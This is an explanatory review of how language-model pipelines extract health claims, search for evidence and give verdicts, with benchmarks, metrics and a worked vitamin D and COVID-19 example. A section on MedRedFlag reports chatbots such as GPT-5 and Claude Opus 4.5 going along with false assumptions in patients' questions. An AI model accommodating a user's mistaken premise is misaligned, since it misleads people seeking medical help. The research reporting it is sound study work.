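# How language model pipelines check health claims against web evidence, and where they go wrong

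## What a health fact-checking pipeline does

A health fact-checking pipeline is a chain of computer programs that takes a text, such as a social media post or a chatbot's answer, picks out a medical claim, searches for published evidence and returns a verdict. A claim is a single statement that evidence can support or refute, such as "vitamin D treats COVID-19". A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible text, performs most of these steps. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) defines the task as determining whether a claim is true by comparing it with relevant evidence, and divides it into five subtasks, from identifying the claim to interpreting the result.

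The design is older than today's language models. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced 185,445 claims for testing fact-checking programs and a simple system that retrieved Wikipedia pages, selected sentences from them and classified the claim. Most later work kept those three steps, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to scientific claims and research abstracts. In these early systems, a small model did the last step and could only classify a claim against a few sentences. Large language models can also write the search queries, read long documents and explain the verdict.

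### Why the model needs retrieved text

A language model can give a verdict without any search, using what it learned in training (its model memory). Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, reviews how this goes wrong. Training rewards plausible wording whether or not it is correct, so a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. Evaluators have found ChatGPT mixing accurate COVID-19 information with outdated guidance, and language models inventing references. Model memory also includes nothing newer than the training data, and it gives the reader no document to check. Retrieval, which means searching the web or a fixed collection for texts that bear on the claim, gives the model newer material and the reader something to check. Nan counts retrieval among the measures that reduce invented content, but warns that incomplete or outdated sources can still mislead a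 model.

How much retrieval helps depends on the claims. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, on all sorts of subjects. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that on 500 of these claims, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right verdict 53.2% of the time with no evidence, while InFact, a checker that uses GPT-4o with a stored collection of web articles, reached 72.4%. The two set-ups may differ in more than the evidence, so retrieval may not account for the whole 19-point difference.

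Web search does not always improve a model's accuracy on health claims. In *Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims with Explainable Reasoning*, Vladika, Hacajová and Matthes (2025) tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini with and without web search. They scored it by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines two kinds of error. Search raised the score from 83.0 to 87.6 on claims from research papers, but lowered it slightly, from 80.8 to 79.6, on everyday health questions. On the same everyday questions, search raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) by almost seven points. The test somewhat favours answering from memory, because the researchers left out every claim whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" and the search supplied only short snippets from the first five results.

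### The five stages

A hypothetical post reads, "Tested positive on Monday. Took high-dose vitamin D and the fever was gone by evening." It doesn't name a disease or claim a cure, but most readers would infer that vitamin D treats COVID-19. A pipeline has to infer this claim before it can check it.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and entity extraction | The post | The claim "vitamin D treats COVID-19" and its entities: vitamin D, COVID-19, high dose, fever |
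| Query writing | The claim and its entities | One or more search queries, such as "vitamin D COVID-19 treatment trial" |
| Search | The queries | A ranked list of web pages or abstracts |
| Article selection | The ranked list | A few texts for the model to read |
| Verdict | The claim and the selected texts | A label, usually with an explanation |

An entity is a drug, disease, symptom, dose or patient group named in a claim. Extraction fails when it misses an important one. If it drops "high-dose" from a claim about supplements, every later stage will process a claim about ordinary supplements, with no way to detect the error.

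The search questions a model writes can drift away from the claim it is checking. Vladika and Hacajová's system has the model write up to five follow-up questions and search for each. One claim they tested, from a tweet, was that severe COVID-19 affects the whole body and causes inflammation and clotting. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, wrote a sensible first question about problems outside the lungs. It then generated questions about which professionals treat severe COVID-19 and what equipment intensive care units use, which don't help determine whether the claim is true.

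The search may return texts that share the claim's words but address a different question. For example, if the claim is that vitamin D treats COVID-19, a search engine that matches on "vitamin D" and "COVID-19" may rank the many studies on preventing infection as high as those on treatment.

Article selection then narrows the list, often with a reranker, a model that reorders search results by how well each fits the claim. Some systems narrow it further to passages, short pieces of a page or abstract. The selected texts form the evidence packet, which goes to the model that judges the claim. Even if every sentence in a packet is accurate, the packet can misrepresent its source. *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) describes a case in which the paper's own selection model picked only the sentences about a possible benefit from an article that concluded the evidence was insufficient.

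The judge is the language model that reads the claim and the evidence packet. Even when the packet contains good evidence, the judge can answer from what it learned in training instead. Vladika and Hacajová observed this when the model gave a wrong label despite evidence to the contrary. Errors arise before and after retrieval, so a wrong verdict alone does not show which stage failed.

*MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole process with a chatbot's answer, which needs one more step than a short post does. A user with gastritis had asked about heartburn and nausea. One language model wrote a long reply, and a second, DeepSeek-V2.5, split it into self-contained statements and kept those that outside evidence could test. It then discarded claims not worth checking, judging by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness. It discarded the claim that a hot water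 bottle relieves stomach pain but kept the claim that proton pump inhibitors reduce stomach acid. The pipeline retrieved the top three pages from Google, a third model condensed them into one evidence text, and the claim was labelled supported. The procedure yielded 7,409 claims from answers to 1,321 questions, between five and six per answer.

### What makes health claims hard

Medical evidence comes in grades. The weakest is the anecdote, one person's account of what happened. The example post is an anecdote. Fevers often fall without treatment, so nobody can know whether this one would have fallen without the vitamin. An observational study compares many people who took a treatment with others who did not, but the groups may also differ in age, health or habits. A randomised controlled trial removes most of that problem by assigning the treatment at random. A systematic review gathers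 all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure and often pools their results in a meta-analysis.

Vladika and Schneider built the HealthFC dataset from 750 health questions that a team at Cochrane Austria had answered for the public. Cochrane is an international charity that organises medical research findings. The team looked for systematic reviews first and turned to individual studies where it found none. At least two people checked the quality of the studies, and the team rated the strength of the evidence on a three-point scale derived from GRADE, a framework for clinical recommendations. For 423 of the 750 questions, the team concluded that the evidence was insufficient, so a checker that always answers yes or no would be wrong on more than half of them. The HealthFC paper also cites an analysis of 2,428 Cochrane reviews in which only 6% of interventions had high-quality evidence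 for their effects.

The vitamin D claim shows how much the grade can matter. *The Effect of Vitamin D Supplementation Post COVID-19 Infection and Related Outcomes* (Sartini, Del Puente and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 randomised trials and eight observational studies, and *Herbal and Dietary Supplements as Adjunctive Treatment for Mild SARS-CoV-2 Infection* gives its main figures. In the observational studies, the odds of death among patients who took vitamin D were 0.45 times those of the others, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 0.86. In the randomised trials, the ratio was 0.80, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.04, which includes 1 (no effect). A packet containing only the observational studies would therefore suggest that vitamin D prevents deaths, even though the trials leave the question open.

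Effects also depend on the patient and the dose. In the same trials, the odds ratio for death was 0.58 among patients over 65 and 1.05 among younger ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Therapeutic effects of vitamin D supplementation on COVID-19 aggravation*, found fewer intensive care admissions in moderate to severe cases across 19 randomised trials. The person who wrote the post was apparently at home with a fever, so neither result applies directly. "High-dose" also has no fixed meaning. *Efficacy and Safety of Vitamin D for COVID-19*, a review that its team keeps updating, sets the threshold at 4,000 international units, while a Brazilian trial gave 200,000 in a single dose.

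A verdict is also correct only as of a certain date, because findings change. That Brazilian trial, published in 2021, found no significant shortening of hospital stays, whereas a small Spanish pilot trial in 2020 had found fewer intensive care admissions with a related compound, as *Vitamin D in Infectious Diseases* recounts. Cochrane's review of evidence up to March 2021 included three trials with 356 participants in total, and the clinicians who rated it for McMaster PLUS's *COVID-19 Evidence Alerts* called the results inconclusive. Three years later, meta-analyses could draw on around twenty trials. Similarly, there were suggestions early in the pandemic that ibuprofen might worsen COVID-19. By that summer, the organisers of TREC (2020), a conference where research groups test search systems on shared tasks, treated news articles repeating those suggestions as potentially misleading.

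Specialists have these difficulties too. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied clinical experts as they checked real social media claims. The experts had trouble connecting the claims to clinical trials, many claims were too vague to test as written, and the final labels involved subjective judgement.

### The verdict labels

Pipelines usually return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The first two require evidence that gives good reason to believe the claim is true or false. For the FEVER dataset, Thorne and Vlachos told annotators not to use their own knowledge. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" gets "not enough evidence" even when a sentence describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

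The label "not enough evidence" is distinct from "false". *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) calls it "unaddressed" and reserves it for claims that the available evidence neither establishes nor contradicts. The paper points out that a judge can miss these claims by treating every related abstract as support or by treating a lack of evidence as contradiction. A judge that abstains, or declines to decide, usually does so by giving this label. The label's meaning varies between test sets. In SciFact, which Wadden and Lin built, it marks an abstract that does not settle the claim. In HealthFC, it means that medical experts searched and found no relevant studies, or only poor ones, which is much more informative to a patient.

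Schlichtkrull and Guo added the label for conflicting evidence. It covers claims on which sources disagree and "cherry-picking", meaning claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) has a similar-looking category called "mixture", but it mostly covers claims with one true part and one false part. For example, expired pancake mix can be dangerous if mould has grown in it, but its age alone does not make it toxic.

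Some researchers avoid an overall verdict. Wadden and Lin label each pair of claim and abstract separately because, they argue, giving a scientific claim a single label would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) do the same in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, where the claim "Vitamin D Lowers Your Risk of COVID-19" is supported by one study and refuted by another. The supporting study linked likely vitamin D deficiency to positive tests. The refuting study compared 51 countries and found no correlation with recovery or death, which is arguably a different question. Human labelers, too, can fail to separate evidence about prevention from evidence about treatment.

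### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a pipeline by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators, called reference labels. Sometimes they also compare its evidence with the texts the annotators relied on, called reference evidence. Accuracy is the share of claims with the right verdict. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others, which is usually the case in health datasets.

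Suppose a test has 100 claims, and a judge gets 82 right:

| Label | Claims with this reference label | Times the judge gave it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80 | 90 | 76 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Refuted | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Not enough evidence | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Precision is the share of the claims given a label that deserved it, which for refuted is 4/6. Recall is the share of the claims deserving a label that received it, here 4/10. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, here 0.56. The judge is right 82% of the time but misses six of the ten false claims. For searching, precision is the share of retrieved texts that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant texts that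 the search retrieved.

Chen and Wang's results show the same gap in practice. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 67.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 46.5 out of 100. GPT-4o mini had higher accuracy, 71.0%, but a lower macro-F1, 42.8, so their ranking depends on the measure. Macro-F1 has a weakness too, because it weighs rare labels as much as common ones. Only about 15 of the 1,159 claims in that test portion are refuted, so a few lucky guesses among them would move the average.

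### The main test sets

Most published figures on health fact-checking come from a few test sets. Unlike the others, the TREC questions mainly test search. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) treats pages with incorrect advice as harmful, which it counts as worse than irrelevant, and scores search systems by how far they rank helpful pages above harmful ones.

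| Test set | Origin of the claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Thorne and colleagues) | 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, many with altered meaning | Introductions of Wikipedia pages |
| SciFact (Wadden and colleagues) | 1,409 claims that annotators wrote from citation sentences in research papers | 5,183 research abstracts |
| PUBHEALTH (Kotonya and Toni) | 11,832 claims from fact-checking sites, news headlines and a news review site | The journalists' own articles |
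| HealthVer (Sarrouti and colleagues) | 1,855 claims from Bing results for questions about COVID-19 | Abstracts of COVID-19 research |
| HealthFC (Vladika and colleagues) | 750 questions from the public and from health news | Articles by medical experts on trials and reviews |
| AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated | Web pages, as far as possible from before the claim |
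| TREC Health Misinformation 2022 (Clarke and colleagues) | 50 yes/no questions, mostly about treatments, from the organisers | Over a billion English web pages from April 2019 |

The origin of a dataset's claims affects how informative a score is. SciFact's refuted claims are negations that an expert wrote, and people on social media rarely write that way. For PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni assumed that health headlines from Associated Press and Reuters were true. These headlines make up 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims, so a model could score well on them by recognising a news agency's style. The reference answers also vary in authority. For the TREC question of whether WD-40, a lubricant, helps arthritis, the source for "no" is the manufacturer's website.

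The balance of labels differs just as much. About 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are labelled "refuted", because journalists tend to pick false claims to investigate, while the largest group in HealthFC is "not enough evidence". A judge that tends to output "refuted" will score well on AVeriTeC and badly on HealthFC. Combining datasets does not remove the problem. Deka and Singh merged five health and biomedical sources into one benchmark, but two of them, PUBHEALTH and HealthVer, supply 1,484 of its 1,752 test claims, so Deka and Singh also report results for each source.

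## Extracting the claim and its medical entities

Before a pipeline can search for evidence, it has to turn a post into a statement that a study could support or refute. This can take four steps: finding the claim, rewriting it to make sense without the rest of the post, splitting it into single facts, and marking the medical entities and the relation between them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt that covers the first three. The model selects a verifiable sentence, makes it stand alone, notes how its parts relate, and then splits it. It can also stop early and output "No verifiable claim". Without that option, a model may produce claims from text that contains none.

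### Finding the claim

Researchers disagree about what counts as a health claim. The prompt in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers any statement about illness, its causes, the effects of foods or medicines, or well-being. *RedHOT* (Wadhwa, Khetan and colleagues, 2022) counts only statements that suggest, openly or by implication, that an intervention causes an outcome. By this definition, a patient who writes that a symptom went away after a doctor prescribed a drug is making a claim as well as describing an experience, because readers may conclude that the drug works.

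Claims of this kind are rare and hard to find. RedHOT's 22,000 Reddit posts on 24 conditions contain about ten questions and thirteen personal experiences for every claim. The highest F1 score any tested model reached was 93.6 out of 100 on questions and 52.6 on claims. Those models were far smaller than today's, so the gap between the two tasks is more informative than the scores themselves.

In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives*, Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 13.22 individual claims per minute in health videos, or about 40 in a three-minute video. A pipeline must either check them all or choose which ones to check. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a contest to extract the one main claim from each social media post. Posts often contained several equally relevant claims, and the team worried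 about models adding content that was not in the post.

### Making claims stand alone and splitting them

A search engine can't find useful evidence on "It worked for me in two days" until "it" is replaced with the name of the treatment. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that such rewriting helps much: a judge can often infer the missing context from the retrieved text, and the rewriting can introduce errors. Evidence from medical answers is more favourable to rewriting, but splitting an answer into separate claims matters more than how those claims are worded.

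FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, splits text into the smallest possible facts. Its developers designed it for biographies, where nearly every sentence states something about one person. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can distort medical advice. One sentence said that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, a doctor may recommend a specialist. GPT-4o mini, following FActScore's prompt, turned this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two present a condition as fact, and the third omits that condition.

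MedScore also uses GPT-4o mini but gives it the surrounding text, eight worked examples and instructions for avoiding each typical fault. The model must keep conditions attached to claims, turn commands into statements and leave out remarks such as "I spoke with your doctor". From 300 answers written by doctors and expanded by a language model, FActScore extracted an average of 28.6 claims per answer and MedScore 13.6. VeriScore, a more selective method, averaged 3.9 and extracted none from 44 of the answers. In a sample of three answers, two annotators judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and nine of VeriScore's ten. Three answers are too few to rank MedScore against VeriScore, but FActScore's share of valid claims was so much lower that the difference still matters. The choice of method also affects the final result. When GPT-4o judged claims from the same answers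 without looking up evidence, it accepted 32% of FActScore's and 70% of MedScore's.

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) keeps related facts together. Physicians had labelled 5,755 single facts in 276 medical answers, and annotators grouped these into 2,524 "snippets", such as a laboratory value with its normal range. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4's F1 on false statements rose from 32.1 to 43.1 when it checked snippets instead of single facts. For snippets that combined several facts, about a quarter of the gain came from rewording and the rest from grouping.

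The benefit of grouping facts depends on the text and the judge. When a program grouped the facts instead of people, four of the six judges scored lower than they had on single facts. On HealthFC, where nearly every claim is one short sentence, grouping did not improve GPT-5.4's score. A pipeline for short posts can therefore usually leave the claim whole, while one for long chatbot answers needs a careful splitter and a strong judge. Two other designs keep single facts but reduce the errors that splitting causes. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to each fact, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) scores the retrieved evidence again against the full claim.

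### Entities, relations and the PICO frame

A simple way to represent a medical claim is as two entities and a relation, for example "vitamin D – treats – COVID-19". *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) uses relations such as "treats" and "causes", with separate negative versions such as "does not treat". In its data, the first entity is usually a treatment or a medical condition, and the second is almost always a condition.

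Such a triple omits the dose, the kind of patient and what "treats" means. Clinical researchers specify these with the PICO frame (patients, intervention, comparison and outcome). A trial might test whether adults with mild COVID-19 (patients) who take a stated dose of vitamin D (intervention) recover faster (outcome) than those who take a placebo (comparison). Social media posts rarely fill all four slots. In one RedHOT post, a user writes that glycopyrrolate has stopped working for hyperhidrosis, or excessive sweating. The post gives a patient group and an intervention, but the annotators marked no outcome.

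Wadhwa and colleagues merged comparisons into interventions because they found the distinction arbitrary. Their best model reached an F1 of 46 for both patients and interventions but only 36 for outcomes. *Identifying and Aligning Medical Claims Made on Social Media with Medical Evidence* (2024) describes the crowdsourced reference labels as noisy, which may partly explain the low score. Errors in outcomes still deserve particular attention because a treatment can improve one outcome and have no effect on another.

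### An entity-based pipeline for tweets

Wührl, Grimminger and Klinger (2023), in *An Entity-based Claim Extraction Pipeline for Real-world Biomedical Fact-checking*, built a complete extraction stage from small models. It is now mainly of historical interest, but they measured the effect of each part, which few later studies do. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A recogniser trained on 2,100 medical tweets marks the entities.
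2. For each pair of entities, the program copies the text from the start of one to the end of the other as a candidate claim.
3. A classifier picks the candidate that looks most like a claim.
4. An existing fact-checking model compares that claim with evidence supplied by the dataset.

The team tested it on 264 tweets about COVID-19 with five versions of MultiVerS, a fact-checking model for scientific claims. The version trained on HealthVer performed best.

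| Text given to the checker | Average F1, five checkers | F1, HealthVer version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tweet | 12.4 | 45.2 |
| Random candidate claim | 13.0 | 35.5 |
| Claim chosen by the pipeline | 16.2 | 41.9 |
| Claim built from human-marked entities | 28.7 | 62.0 |

Extracting the claim helped a great deal when people had marked the medical entities. When an entity recogniser marked them instead, most of the gain disappeared, and the strongest checker did better on the original tweets than on the extracted claims. The recogniser was the weak part, with an F1 of only 34 on these tweets for finding the exact words and the right entity type. A poor extractor can therefore be worse than none, at least for a checker that handles informal text well.

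### Linking entities to a knowledge base

Posts and research papers use different words, such as "blood clots" in a tweet and "venous thromboembolic events" in an abstract. Entity linking is meant to address this by matching each mention to an entry in a knowledge base, such as the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical terms and their synonyms.

Replacing the tweets' words with standard UMLS names lowered the average F1 from 29.7 to 22.6, although Wührl and colleagues had expected this linking to help. The linker found an entry for only 69% of the mentions. In a sample of 25 mentions, it got 15 right, chose a related concept for six and an unrelated one for four. It linked "COVID" to the Covi Anxiety Scale, so a claim that COVID causes breathlessness became a claim about a psychological questionnaire.

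A system can link every phrase to a medical concept and still get some of the links wrong. *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling* (Clark and Joshi, 2026) reports that its system found a UMLS concept for all 12,101 phrases it looked up. However, the system accepted approximate matches, and the figure doesn't measure how many were correct. Newer linkers, such as the one in *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026), combine a language model with retrieval. With any linker, it is safer to add the standard term to the search and keep the claim's own wording, because a bad link then produces one poor query without changing the claim.

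Some pipelines use the link to look up an answer directly. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that links each entity to DBpedia, a knowledge graph that stores facts in the form "Barack Obama – birthplace – Hawaii". The program collects the facts directly attached to the entity, keeps the five that best match the claim and asks a model for a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", the model rewrites the claim as three to five web queries, and the program judges the claim again using the five best snippets.

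On 1,000 general claims from FEVER, the graph alone had a precision of 94.4 but a recall of 73.4. With GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout, web search alone reached an F1 of 90.9, and adding the graph raised it to 91.7. The team removed every claim labelled "not enough evidence" from this test. In a comparison that included them, accuracy was 70.2%.

The design was not tested on health claims and suits them less well. A simple triple has no place for a dose, a patient group or the strength of the evidence. The program also stops as soon as the graph yields a verdict, so a wrong link could end the check before any web search.

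### How extraction changes a claim

Each of these extraction errors leaves the later stages checking a different claim from the one in the post.

The extractor can drop a dose or condition that the claim depends on. Suppose someone posts that taking 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, which is false and dangerous. If the extractor drops the dose, the search finds plenty of evidence that paracetamol is safe at normal doses, and the judge returns "supported". Huang and colleagues saw this in their tests, where claims that had become too general matched many documents and the judge accepted them. The missing condition may also be in the patient's history. In Iqbal and colleagues' data, 124 snippets (4.9%) had one label as general statements and a different one for the patient in question.

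Extraction can lose a claim's negation. One tweet in the 2023 study said that vaccines don't use the live virus that causes COVID-19. The program copied only the text between two human-marked entities, which left "live virus that causes covid-19". The checker then had no statement about vaccines to test, so it answered "not enough evidence". When the automatic pipeline kept the negation, the checker correctly answered "supported". A worse error is possible with another tweet, which said that the COVID vaccine doesn't cause fertility problems. Without "doesn't", the later stages would look for evidence that the vaccine causes them, find evidence against that, and mark a true tweet as refuted.

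An extractor may weaken a causal claim to an association. For example, it may rewrite "Vitamin D cured my COVID" as "vitamin D is associated with recovery from COVID-19", which observational studies can support even if the vitamin does nothing. Splitting a claim can also remove the causal link. If "A because B" becomes "A" and "B", both may be true even if B is not the reason for A, and the link goes unchecked. For causal and conditional chains, GPT-5.4's F1 on false statements was 30.4 with single facts and 38.7 with snippets, the largest gain among the patterns that join several facts.

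### Stories without an explicit claim

The most difficult posts never state the claim that readers take away. *TAIGR* (Nakshatri, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the vitamin D post. An influencer tests positive for COVID-19, remarks that vitamin D is essential for immune function, takes some, and says the fever broke in three hours. A claim checker skips the two personal statements as not worth checking and correctly approves the one about immune function, but viewers still conclude that vitamin D cures COVID-19.

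TAIGR first has a language model write down a video's main recommendation, whether stated or implied. It then maps which of the video's statements support that recommendation, retrieves abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and calculates how far the evidence backs the recommendation. The evaluation compared TAIGR with three other methods on 195 TikTok transcripts, with labels derived mostly from expert fact-checks. TAIGR used GPT-4.1 mini for its language tasks.

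| Method | Macro-F1, all videos | Implied takeaway | Stated takeaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the separate claims | 30 | 21 | 31 |
| LOKI, an existing claim checker | 43 | 35 | 43 |
| Check only the takeaway | 42 | 44 | 41 |
| TAIGR | 52 | 65 | 49 |

Checking the takeaway doubled the score on videos that only implied their message. In one of these videos, a patient with COVID-19 says that a doctor and nursing friends recommended ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. LOKI extracted the claim that they had recommended it and searched for the drug's general uses, but did not check whether ivermectin treats COVID-19.

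The test probably overstates how well the takeaway methods work. The researchers chose most of the videos by matching takeaways a model had already extracted to claims that experts had reviewed, so videos with badly extracted takeaways were less likely to be included. Inferring a video's message is useful, but in a separate check of 100 videos, human annotators accepted only 75% of the model's takeaways.

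Clark and Joshi describe a more dangerous kind of story. A patient writes that stable blood sugar matters and mentions a regular schedule of 20 units of insulin, but says that because of the cost they have started spacing out doses on days when they feel fine. The medical terms are all correct, but spacing out doses this way could be fatal. The post never states the claim that needs checking, which is that people on insulin can safely delay doses when they feel well. Clark and Joshi argue that fact-checkers would miss this claim, but they did not run one to test this.

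Their own system marks who did what and with what result, and it found those pieces of text with an F1 of 85. It was much worse at identifying how they connect. Of the 47 times it labeled an outcome as leading to an action, such as low blood sugar leading to a hospital visit, 13 were correct.

A simpler approach is to ask for implied claims directly. The prompt in *Better with Experience* (2026), which describes a system for writing health notes on social media posts, requests claims "made or strongly implied" by the post. This keeps the extractor from discarding every anecdote, though it may still infer the wrong claim.

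### False assumptions inside questions

People also put claims in questions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has found a small bump under an armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. An extractor that follows the question will produce something like "chemotherapy treats lymphoma", which the pipeline will correctly support without checking the assumption that the bump is lymphoma. No published study can show whether one person's bump is lymphoma, but a pipeline can check the general claim that a small armpit bump usually means lymphoma, and advise the person to see a doctor.

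The MedRedFlag dataset contains 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians had corrected a false assumption in the question instead of answering as asked. Researchers tested five language models on 100 of them. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of cases, but in 73% it still gave the information the mistaken question called for. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) were 78% and 60%. Even when the researchers gave Opus a list of the false assumptions, it went along with them in 33% of cases.

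Retrieval did not solve the problem. With five retrieved medical passages, GPT-5 corrected assumptions less often (75%) but also went along with them slightly less often (67%). The chatbots were answering patients, so these percentages do not apply directly to fact-checking. They suggest, however, that a pipeline should extract the assumptions as claims before it searches, because passages retrieved for the original question may never mention them.

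### The vitamin D post

The hypothetical vitamin D post makes three literal claims: the writer tested positive, took a high dose of vitamin D, and no longer had a fever that evening. All three may be true, and medical literature can't confirm or refute any of them. The implied claim is that high-dose vitamin D treats COVID-19.

In PICO form, the patient is someone of unknown age who probably has COVID-19 and is apparently at home. The intervention is vitamin D in an unstated "high" dose. The post gives no comparison, though readers will presumably imagine the same illness without the vitamin. The outcome is the end of a fever within a day. The verdict depends on how much of this reaches the search:

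| Claim passed on | Evidence that bears on it | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's fever was gone by evening | None in the medical literature | Discarded, or not enough evidence |
| Vitamin D is associated with fewer deaths from COVID-19 | Observational studies, with an odds ratio for death of 0.45 | Supported |
| Vitamin D treats COVID-19 | Randomised trials, with an unclear effect on deaths and mixed results on intensive care and hospital stays | Not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence |
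| High-dose vitamin D ends a COVID-19 fever within a day | The same trials, whose main results concern other outcomes | Not enough evidence |

The second row is the most harmful mistake, because a reader could take "supported" as approval of the cure. The last row is closest to what the post implies, but a search for that exact wording may miss the treatment trials. A sensible extractor would send the judge "high-dose vitamin D treats COVID-19", with the fever as the outcome and the original post attached for context. It should also mark the claim as inferred, and the final explanation should include that label, because the writer never stated the claim and may not have meant it.

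## Writing queries and searching

Once the extractor has produced a claim, such as "high-dose vitamin D treats COVID-19", the pipeline has to write queries that will find evidence for and against it. There are five common ways to do this:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim verbatim | high-dose vitamin D treats COVID-19 |
| A neutral question | Does high-dose vitamin D help people with COVID-19? |
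| Keywords for a medical database | ("vitamin D" OR cholecalciferol) AND (COVID-19 OR SARS-CoV-2) AND trial |
| Several varied queries | vitamin D COVID-19 treatment randomised trial; vitamin D COVID-19 no effect; vitamin D coronavirus hospital stay |
| A follow-up question, written after the first results | Does vitamin D shorten mild COVID-19 in people at home? |

The simplest method is to search for the claim verbatim. *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes CER, a checker that searches PubMed abstracts this way. Verbatim searching works best when the claim uses the same words as the research, which tweets seldom do. A keyword query can allow for different wording by joining alternative terms with OR, as in "vitamin D" OR cholecalciferol (a common form of the vitamin), and it can require each part of the claim with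 AND. Each added AND excludes papers, so a query that requires the dose, the patients and the outcome may return nothing.

Using several varied queries makes the results depend less on any one wording. The model can also ask follow-up questions based on what it has found, for example when all the first results are about hospital patients. These follow-ups take more time and can drift away from the claim.

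### How wording changes the results

"Vitamin D cures COVID" is a leading query because it already contains an answer. A search engine that matches words will rank pages containing "cures" higher, but that word is rare in reports of clinical trials. The query "Vitamin D COVID-19 treatment randomised trial" contains no answer and uses words that are common in those reports.

Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results*, measured how search results change when GPT-4 rewrites short health queries. The model first wrote a paragraph about what the searcher probably wanted to know and what helpful and harmful pages would contain, then used it to write five new queries. The researchers ran the old and new queries on the TREC health collections, where human assessors had already judged the pages. They scored each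 ranking from 0 to 1 on its similarity to an ideal list of helpful pages, and separately from 0 to 1 on its similarity to a list with the most harmful pages at the top.

| TREC questions | Search method | Helpful score, old → new queries | Harmful score, old → new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keyword | 0.214 → 0.197 | 0.047 → 0.045 |
| 2020 | Keyword, then reranker | 0.226 → 0.274 | 0.078 → 0.085 |
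| 2021 | Keyword | 0.129 → 0.106 | 0.145 → 0.103 |
| 2021 | Keyword, then reranker | 0.132 → 0.138 | 0.136 → 0.134 |
| 2022 | Keyword | 0.173 → 0.095 | 0.144 → 0.056 |
| 2022 | Keyword, then reranker | 0.179 → 0.189 | 0.131 → 0.135 |

On the 2022 questions, rewording the queries cut the keyword search's harmful score by 61%, but also its helpful score by 45%. With a reranker, rewording made little difference on the 2021 and 2022 questions. On the 2020 questions, it brought up more helpful pages and slightly more harmful ones.

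The rewrites that pushed harmful pages down often mentioned scientific evidence or safety. One turned "baking soda cancer" into a query for evidence from health organisations. But changing "vitamin d asthma attacks" to "Scientific studies on vitamin D and asthma prevention" made the results worse. This may be because the rewrite also changed the question, from attacks in people who have asthma to preventing the disease.

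A query that assumes an answer can improve a search if that answer is right. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, had GPT-3 guess the answer to each of the 50 TREC questions from 2022 and rewrite the question as a statement of that answer. When a reranker used these statements instead of the questions, the helpful score rose from 0.28 to 0.33 and the harmful score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. GPT-3 guessed right on 86% of the questions. On the others, the reranker presumably favoured pages that agreed with the wrong guess. This is a serious drawback for a fact-checker, because the judge would receive evidence chosen to match another model's guess.

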